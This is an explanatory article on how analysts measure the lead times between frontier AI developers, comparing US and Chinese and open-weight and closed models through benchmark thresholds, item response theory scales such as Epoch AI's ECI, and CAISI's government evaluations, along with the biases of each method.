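# Lead times between frontier AI developers and how they are measured

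## What a lead time is and what has to be fixed before it can be measured

The lead time of one AI developer over another is the time between the first developer reaching a level of capability and the second reaching it. Analysts usually give it in months and call it a lag when describing it from the follower's side. The term applies mostly to the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models from under two months to about eight months behind the frontier. Much of that spread comes from differences in how analysts measure the lag.

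A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text or code. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 and about half that for DeepSeek V4 Pro of April 2026, although the DeepSeek model is far more capable. Developers have learned to get more capability from each operation, so compute alone does not reliably show who is ahead.

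A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers and never get a copy of the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and further train them. "Open-weight" is narrower than "open". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers often describe a model as open when they have shared only the weights and kept back other components, such as the training data.

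Analysts compare what models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) likens the models to students and the tasks to exam questions.

The length of a lead matters because it is the time a leader has before others hold the same capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a "preparation time" in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before similar hacking skill appears in a model that anyone can download. Users can strip out such a model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Lead times also matter for proposals to halt AI development by treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of such a pause, starts with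 a follower six months behind the leader and calculates how soon it would catch up if it cheated.

### The three comparisons

Some estimates compare the leading lab with the other leading labs, most of them American. Epoch AI compares their models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single score. Between GPT-4 and June 2026, 17 more models took the top spot, and the median time they held it was about seven weeks. A company's lead can last longer than a single model's because companies sometimes overtake their own models, as OpenAI did in December 2024 when o1 displaced o1-mini.

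Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones to measure how long a capability stays on company servers before anyone can download it. Still others compare Chinese developers with American ones, which is the comparison politicians usually have in mind.

The open–closed comparison and the US–China comparison overlap heavily. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models remain closed. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, also found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. American companies publish open-weight models too, but *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the best Chinese ones overtook them in late 2024 and have led since. Since then, the strongest open-weight model has often also been the strongest Chinese model.

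The gap between open and closed models can differ from the gap between China and the United States. In the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The gap between open and closed models had therefore disappeared for some weeks, but China was no closer to the frontier than before.

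Chinese companies also keep some models closed. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* described new closed models from Alibaba and Z.ai and attributed them to the need to make money. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max then became the top Chinese language model on one widely used index, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. A model like that shortens China's lag but not the open-weight lag. But by August, Alibaba had published the weights of a Max-tier flagship for the first time, according to Yicai's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

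### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

Suppose a leader scores 50 on a benchmark in July and 60 in December, and a follower reaches 50 in November. The backward-looking gap is how much later the follower reached its current score than the leader did, which here is four months. The forward-looking gap is how much later the follower will reach the leader's current score of 60. If the follower gets there the following June, this gap will have been six months, but until then any figure for it is a forecast.

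Most published lags are backward-looking for this reason, so they describe only scores the follower has already reached. The leader's jump to 60 may be the most important event of the year, but a lag timed from matched scores will not reflect it until the follower also reaches 60.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both gaps after Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Kimi K3 scored about as high on the ECI as the best American models had four to five months earlier. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 took Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had launched for selected partners in April, and extended the trend line of the best Chinese models until it reached the same score. The line reaches that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch.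 This second estimate is much less certain than the first. Its 90 percent range runs from under nine months to over fourteen. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, so scaling01 had to convert one from Anthropic's own index, and the projection assumes that Chinese progress keeps its recent pace.

The two gaps are equal only when the follower retraces the leader's path at the leader's speed. The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* does not, because it advances partly on knowledge that spreads from the leader, which helps it less as the gap closes. In one case, a follower that starts six months behind and keeps working in secret while the leader stands still takes 9.1 months to catch up.

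### The choices behind an estimate

Anyone who estimates a lead time has to decide which ability to compare, which models to count, which date to give each model, and how to treat progress that comes in jumps.

The choice of which ability to test can by itself determine the measured lead. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on problems from a mathematics competition, where both scored 96 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its makers keep mostly private, DeepSeek's model scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with American models about two months old, but on the benchmarks CAISI chose before seeing any results, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

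Kimi K3 had a similar reception. The day after its launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited tests of front-end coding in which it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and to agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps by itself. So a developer can be close to the frontier on the tasks that index favors and further behind in general.

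The measured lag depends on which models are counted. Leaving out a strong follower lengthens it, and leaving out a strong leader shortens it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers 47 models but omits Moonshot AI, Z.ai and other Chinese labs because their releases for English-speaking users had been minor. Seven months later, Moonshot had the strongest model in China. The newest models are especially hard to include because few people have tested them. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that its estimate of the gap was probably too large, since recent open-weight models had too few results to receive a score. The alternative is to score new models on limited evidence. CAISI based its first estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and gave it a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. Most estimates also count only released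 models, which understates the lag whenever a leader has a better model it hasn't released.

A released model can have several dates. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, and Epoch AI's data include both dates. Any lag behind o3 is almost four months longer when measured from the announcement. Kimi K3 was usable on July 16, 2026, but Moonshot planned to publish the weights on July 27. The earlier date is better for comparing American and Chinese capability, and the later one for studying what anyone can download. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* uses announcement dates where they are available, which makes sense because it studies how markets react to news.

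The jumps arise because developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. On the ECI, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex of February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro of March 5. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model and 4.4 months counting from the stronger. Fitting a smooth line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines gives 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers the lines because they show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but concedes that they would hide a sudden break in the trend, which some people took Kimi K3 to be.

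Scores are also noisy, so an analyst needs a rule for when two models are level. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI treated an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. This gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher would have given six. For its comparison of China and the United States, Epoch AI treated scores within one point as equal, and found an average lag of seven months since 2023. It found a lag of three and a half months for open-weight models over much the same period, but part of the difference may be due to the stricter one-point rule, so the two figures alone don't show that Chinese developers were twice as far behind.

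Analysts also measure the lag from different dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker by yaroslavvb, counts from the earliest closed model that reached the follower's score. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the leader was no better than the follower. In the example of the leader with 50 in July and 60 in December, a follower with 50 in November is four months behind by the tracker's rule. By Epoch's rule it has no lag in November, because the leader's best score is still 50. Once the leader reaches 60, the lag by Epoch's rule grows by a day every day until the follower improves.

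### Points and months

Analysts also express gaps in points, meaning how much higher the leader scores on a given day. On a chart of scores over time, the lag in months is the horizontal distance between two developers' curves, and the difference in points is the vertical distance. A follower can lag by months even when the difference in points is zero. In the example, both developers have a score of 50 in November, although the follower reached it four months after the leader. In December the difference grows to ten points, even though the follower's score has not changed.

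Vertical figures also depend on the scale. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale. Every 200 points on that scale triple the odds of solving a task, so on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. CAISI's horizontal figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro was a lag of about eight months.

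Converting a gap in ECI points into months requires a rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gap between open-weight and closed models averaged eight points in early 2026. At that rate, eight points is just under seven months. This is close to the six months that Epoch's strict matching rule would have produced, and well above the four that Epoch reported. The rate also changes over time. Epoch AI found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. If the pace doubled to its current rate, a follower that stayed eight points behind would see its lag fall from almost fourteen months to just under seven.

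## Timing when a follower reaches the same benchmark score

The most direct way to measure a lag is to pick a benchmark score and compare the dates on which the leader and the follower first reached it. The result depends heavily on the benchmark and score chosen, so analysts usually average many comparisons. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in May, did this for open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks.

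### From release dates to a lag

Ihle first set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. ARC-AGI-2 has narrower steps because several models had similar scores. The thresholds for tests run by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete, are task lengths in minutes.

The lag at each threshold is the time between the release dates of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it. If the first closed model to pass 40 percent was released in March and the first open-weight model to do so was released in September, the lag at 40 percent is six months. Sometimes the same two models are the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark. Ihle counts such a pair only once per benchmark, so that one large jump doesn't dominate the average.

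Few benchmarks have results for every model, and a missing result can make the measured lag start or end too late. Ihle therefore discarded any threshold where this would probably have changed the lag significantly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgments, and Ihle overruled some of them, always to keep a data point that Claude had rejected. Ihle then drew a smoothed average through the remaining data points, of which there were about 110.

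Many of the measured lags start from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on September 12, 2024. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and it crossed several thresholds that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. R1 crossed several of the same thresholds, with a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months, on each. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also found a lag of 130 days for R1, using a combined score from Artificial Analysis.

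The 4.3-month figure applies only to tests on which R1 caught up with o1. R1 did not catch up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that Ihle runs. An earlier analysis of that benchmark, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found that open-weight models had still not matched o1 eleven months after o1's first release. By then, DeepSeek had updated R1, and three other Chinese developers had roughly caught up with DeepSeek. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averaged several benchmarks from the period into one score, on which R1 was 12.1 points below o1. By that measure, the updated R1 of May 2025 was the first open-weight model to close the gap, after 8.5 months.

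The measured lead also depends on how far apart the thresholds are. If they are five points apart, a follower that scores 41 percent counts as having caught up with a leader that scored 44 percent, because both have passed 40 and neither has reached 45. Under a rule that required the follower to match the leader's exact score, the lead would continue until the follower reached 44 percent.

### Private and public benchmarks

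Nine of Ihle's benchmarks have public questions, which a developer can train on deliberately or by accident. In the other eight, some or all of the questions are private. In May 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

On both sets the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, which Ihle takes as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. Restricting the follower group to Chinese open-weight models gives almost the same result from July 2024 onward, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese lag was notably longer.

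Some of the growth in the lag since R1 could come from changes in the mix of tests over time. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark is useful for a limited time, because developers improve on it until the best models score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. Ihle included MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, mainly to cover the early years, while harder tests supply the recent data points.

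Ihle attributes the difference between private and public benchmarks to developers of open-weight models training toward the public tests, failing to filter all the test questions out of their training data, or both. Their models then reach a public threshold before they have the general ability that the score is supposed to indicate. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects in April 2026, also presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American labs do, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he doesn't think this alone explains their high scores, and he calls the models "genuinely strong."

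The lag on real work may be even longer if developers train toward tests. Ihle suspects that they train on the kinds of tasks benchmarks contain, even when the exact questions are private, and that large closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Ihle calls this speculation, and none of the 17 benchmarks can test it directly.

Another possible reason for the difference is that the private benchmarks test different things from the public ones. When Ihle sorted the benchmarks by subject, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private. The data therefore can't show whether open-weight models are further behind on reasoning because of the subject or because the questions are secret.

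Another possible cause is faulty hosting. Evaluators who want to protect private questions often run Chinese open-weight models through third-party hosting companies that promise not to store data. Ihle does this for WeirdML, and so do METR and Epoch AI for some of their tests. A badly configured host can lower a model's score, which delays the date when the follower reaches the benchmark score and lengthens the measured lag.

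In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured how large this effect can be by running three open-weight models on its own servers and comparing the results with those from commercial hosts. Some hosts cut off the answers of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 before it had finished reasoning. On a sample of difficult questions, the most restrictive hosts scored at most half as high as Artificial Analysis's servers. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22 percent on a test of using software tools, against 37 percent on Artificial Analysis's servers. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Artificial Analysis's results. An evaluator who compares several hosts should notice errors as large as those with GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. Smaller errors are harder to detect, but they could explain a difference of four months only if they affected most of the private benchmarks.

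Some closed labs may also have seen questions that are supposed to be private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, sends its test questions to closed models through the developers' servers and to open-weight models through third-party hosts. If a closed lab benefited from this access, its models reached the score thresholds too early, which made the lag look longer. Ihle counts two versions of FrontierMath and two of ARC-AGI, so this concern applies to half of the private benchmarks.

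Self-reported scores distort the results on public benchmarks because developers can choose settings that favor their own models. Developers themselves reported about 70 percent of the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and most of those on MMLU. On the older tests, this affects both leaders and followers, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it affects mainly the followers. Epoch AI's data for that exam included almost no Chinese open-weight models, so Ihle added five from other sources. For every threshold on that exam that an open-weight model was first to cross, the score was self-reported. Epoch AI did run all the models itself on three of the nine public benchmarks.

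Weak hosting and privileged access lengthen the private lag, and flattering self-reports probably shorten the public lag. All three would exaggerate the gap between the lags, so the true ratio is probably lower than the nearly twofold ratio Ihle measured.

A change to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index suggests that at least some of the difference is real. Artificial Analysis began giving private tests more weight in September 2026, which it said was "to prevent gaming." In October it released a fifth version, with 60 percent of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, and reported that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. This gap is measured in points rather than months. The new version also added harder coding and science tasks, so privacy may account for only part of the increase.

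### Lucky scores, running clocks and jumps

Even with perfect data, the threshold method has a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. Scores vary by chance, and the first model to cross a threshold often scored a little above its true ability. The more models a group enters, the more likely it is that one of them will score too high by chance.

Suppose five closed models and two open-weight models all have a true ability just below a threshold, and each has a 10 percent chance of crossing it by luck. The chance that at least one closed model crosses is 41 percent, compared with 19 percent for the open-weight models. Benchmarks usually include more closed models, so luck is more likely to produce an early crossing by a closed model than by an open-weight one, which makes the measured lag too long. Ihle did not correct for this but suggested that a combined scale such as the ECI could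 help estimate the effect.

A gap that no open-weight model has closed yet has no final length, so it can't enter the average. The effect of leaving it out depends on the date an analyst assigns to each closed gap. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 could describe the gap in September 2024, when it opened, or in January 2025, when it closed. If an analyst used the opening dates, the data for recent months would contain only gaps that had closed quickly, and the lag would always seem to have just shrunk. Ihle uses the closing dates, which makes current figures comparable with past ones but also makes the measure backward-looking.

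When an open-weight model crosses an old threshold, it adds the full delay to the average at once. One reader asked Ihle why Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, was recorded as ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when closed models with better scores were less than ten months old. Ihle replied that the model was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months.

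The same discussion considered a hypothetical case in which the ARC Prize Foundation had officially scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 40 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The model would have crossed several thresholds on the same day. It would have been about five months behind at the levels closed models first reached in November 2025, and eight to nine months behind at lower levels they had reached earlier. Ihle's method would average these lags, whereas an analyst who looked only for the first closed model to equal DeepSeek's score would report a lag of about five months. Ihle's average measures how long open-weight users waited for each level of capability, including the levels the new model skipped, while the other figure measures only how long ago a closed model first reached the new model's score.

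Jumps in score between releases also affect the result when analysts use a model's exact score. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months, measured from the launches of the Anthropic models just above and just below it, Claude Fable 5 (37 days earlier) and Claude Opus 4.8 (49 days earlier). The fitted trend lines were 2.9 months apart, about twice as much, because Kimi K3 scored well above the trend of earlier Chinese models. The trend lines overstate the current lag if Kimi K3 marked a lasting change of pace, but if it was an exception, the shorter figures describe only one good release.

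### The lag on the Artificial Analysis index over time

Applying the method to a single index can show how the lag has changed while the set of tests stays the same. The tracker by yaroslavvb does this with version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, using scores from June 17, 2026. It includes only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. It matches each one to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high.

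The longest lag was 9.8 months, between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3, which reached the same level when it was released in December 2024. The lag later fell to 2.2 months, the shortest in the data, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The tracker gives the recent range as about two to three and a half months.

These lead times are shorter than Ihle's partly because the tracker uses only the highest score a new model reaches, which excludes the long waits at lower scores.

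The fall in the lag depends on what the index measures. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the index and found that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take this forecast seriously and repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them was almost constant, at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from fifteen months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. The falling lag on the headline index therefore mainly reflects open-weight developers catching up in coding, which makes it easier to reconcile with Ihle's finding that the lag has grown since R1.

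Another weakness of the tracker is that it scores old models on new tests. With version 4.1, Artificial Analysis shifted the index further toward agent tasks. Few models could do such tasks in 2023, and yaroslavvb warns that scores from that year are too low to rank the models reliably. The tracker leaves out Solar Mini, an early model, because the index ranked it above clearly stronger open-weight models of the same period. The 9.8-month figure for DeepSeek V3 therefore compares two models from 2024 on tasks chosen in 2026, and it may differ from the gap users would have noticed at the time.

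Artificial Analysis has since introduced a Progress Index, which puts results from its different tests on one continuous scale for comparisons over time. The charts of open-weight and closed models in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now use this index. Raschka used it on December 3, 2026, the day Dborin's line had reached zero. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 93 days earlier.

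Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. No stronger open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. The tracker by yaroslavvb records lags only on release days, when they are shortest. If open-weight developers set a new record every two months, the lag on an average day would be about a month longer than on release days.

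## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A lag measured on one benchmark applies only to that benchmark, and models released years apart often have no useful benchmark in common. Epoch AI and CAISI both address this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the same table of results.

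### How item response theory works

CAISI uses the simplest version. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73 percent if the model's ability is one unit higher and falls to 27 percent if it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

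This makes it possible to compare test-takers who never took the same test. Suppose Ann scores 50 percent on an easy exam and Ben scores 50 percent on a hard one. Cleo takes both, scoring 73 percent on the easy exam and 27 percent on the hard one. If all the questions within an exam are equally difficult, Cleo's ability is one unit above the easy exam's difficulty and one unit below the hard exam's, so the exams are two units apart. Ann's ability matches the easy exam's difficulty and Ben's matches the hard exam's, so Ben is two units ahead of Ann. On any given question, his odds of success would be e^2, or about 7.4, times hers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, applies the same idea to AI models. Models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, as Cleo links the two exams.

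The ECI therefore doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit uses only existing results, but a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify. A score near zero or 100 percent shows only that a model is far below or far above a test's difficulty. CAISI, however, sometimes fills in a missing score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it had results on only part of its hacking benchmark and used IRT to estimate the overall score.

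Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a single item and adds a third quantity, the slope α. A model with capability C has an expected score of σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D. With a steep slope, scores rise quickly as models pass the benchmark's difficulty. In Epoch AI's worked example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the frontier's recent pace of roughly 14 points a year, that is two and a half years of progress for WeirdML and less than a year for ARC-AGI.

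The formula contains only differences, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change none of its predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also refits the whole index as new results arrive, which changes the scores of old models. In Epoch AI's data, o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in October 2025 but less than three points below in May 2026, although neither model had changed. Point gaps from different versions of the index are therefore not strictly comparable.

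### Epoch AI's estimates of the lag

Epoch AI calculated how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones on each day between 2023 and December 2025, and found an average lag of seven months. Each day's lag is the time since the best American model last scored no more than one point above that day's best Chinese model. The lags ranged from four to 14 months. The longest was the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024.

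At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came close, with 145.3 points against o3's 146.8, but the gap was just too large for the matching rule. In mid-December the lag therefore stood at eight months and was still growing. With a tolerance of two points, Qwen3-Max would have counted as level with o3. The lag would then have been about five months, measured from July, when xAI released the slightly stronger Grok 4. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max, 140 to 153, is too wide to determine which lag is right.

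In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three and a half months, rounded to three in the headline. Its May 2026 estimate was four months. The October estimate was very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months for the lag. It also put the average gap at seven points, with a 90 percent range of zero to 14.

Epoch described the newer gap of four months as slightly larger, but it is well within the older range, and the two estimates average over different things. In October, Epoch averaged the horizontal distance between the open and closed curves over levels of the ECI. In May, it averaged over days, as it had for China. A slow catch-up can take many days but cover only a few ECI points, so it counts for more in an average over days. The long wait for a match to GPT-4 was one such catch-up. This may be another reason why Epoch's seven-month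 figure for China was twice its October figure for open-weight models.

### Why an eight-point gap became a four-month lag

Epoch AI likens the eight-point gap of early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Even at 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months, but the reported lag was four months.

Most of the difference comes from the test Epoch used to decide when an open-weight model had caught up. Epoch drew many random samples from its benchmark results, refitted the index on each one, and compared the open-weight model with each earlier leader. It counted the open-weight model as level with a leader if the model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits, even if the leader was ahead in the other 95 percent.

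Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, shows how much this can matter. It scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with 153.5, so a strict comparison puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind on its release day. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December with 154.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5 with 155.9. If Kimi K2.6 passed the 5 percent test against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro but failed it against GPT-5.3 Codex, its lag would be measured from February 5 and come to two and a half months.

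The 5 percent test counts the follower as caught up unless the data rule out a tie. This favors the follower most when models have few results, because their scores are the most uncertain. Epoch required a strictly higher score and got a lag of six months, which is probably closer to the typical lag. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

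### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It runs the models itself, whereas Epoch AI gathers many of its scores from other sources. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first results in September 2025, from a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1.

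In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, both Chinese models scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 74. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 37. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent and GPT-5 scored 92. CAISI didn't convert the results of either evaluation into a lead time in months.

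In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, after testing it on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To place the model on a timeline, CAISI fitted an item response theory (IRT) scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving each domain equal weight. V4 Pro scored 800 points on this scale, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260.

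On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

These odds apply to single tasks, not whole benchmarks. V4 scored 46 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Multiplying the corresponding odds by 14 would give GPT-5.5 a score of 92 percent, but it scored 79 percent. A benchmark usually contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can solve, which narrows the gap between their average scores. A gap of 33 percentage points on a benchmark can therefore reflect a much larger gap on tasks of medium difficulty.

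CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. The lag had apparently fallen from eight months to six in less than three months. But CAISI had changed its tests, dropping ARC-AGI-2, and with it the abstract reasoning domain, and adding a benchmark for building software exploits. On the seven non-hacking tests used in both evaluations, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other, so at least some of the apparent catch-up may come from the new mix of tests.

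### The dispute over CAISI's results

V4 matched two-month-old models, including Claude Opus 4.6, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI's scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 show where those figures disagree with the eight-month estimate.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
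| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 was ahead of Opus 4.6, or no more than five points behind, on six of the nine benchmarks. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), and the longer lag depends largely on those.

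Outsiders can't fully check CAISI's benchmark results. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and keeps it private. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are also mostly private, though the ARC Prize Foundation, which holds them, is independent of the US government. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, but CAISI partly estimated V4's score on it. Still, Ihle's figure of eight to ten months for the lag on private benchmarks, also from May 2026, suggests that CAISI's estimate is not out of line with results from outside the government.

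Critics also point to CAISI's interests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* wrote that the center "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasted CAISI's finding of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST says CAISI is important for advancing American leadership in AI. When the first DeepSeek evaluation appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

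CAISI's report on V4 answers such doubts in two ways. The agency had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. To check that it was running the model properly, it also reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

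These steps make a rigged or careless test unlikely, but they don't show that the choice of benchmarks was neutral, since an agency can commit in advance to tests on which Chinese models are already known to be weak. The weighting also matters. As the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, ARC-AGI-2 could carry up to a fifth of the total weight, as much as the three mathematics tests together. Although the gap had been widening, CAISI's next estimate was shorter, which doesn't suggest that the agency was steering its estimates toward ever larger American leads.

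The center's independence has since become less certain. In the fall of 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center six months earlier, which was around the time it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

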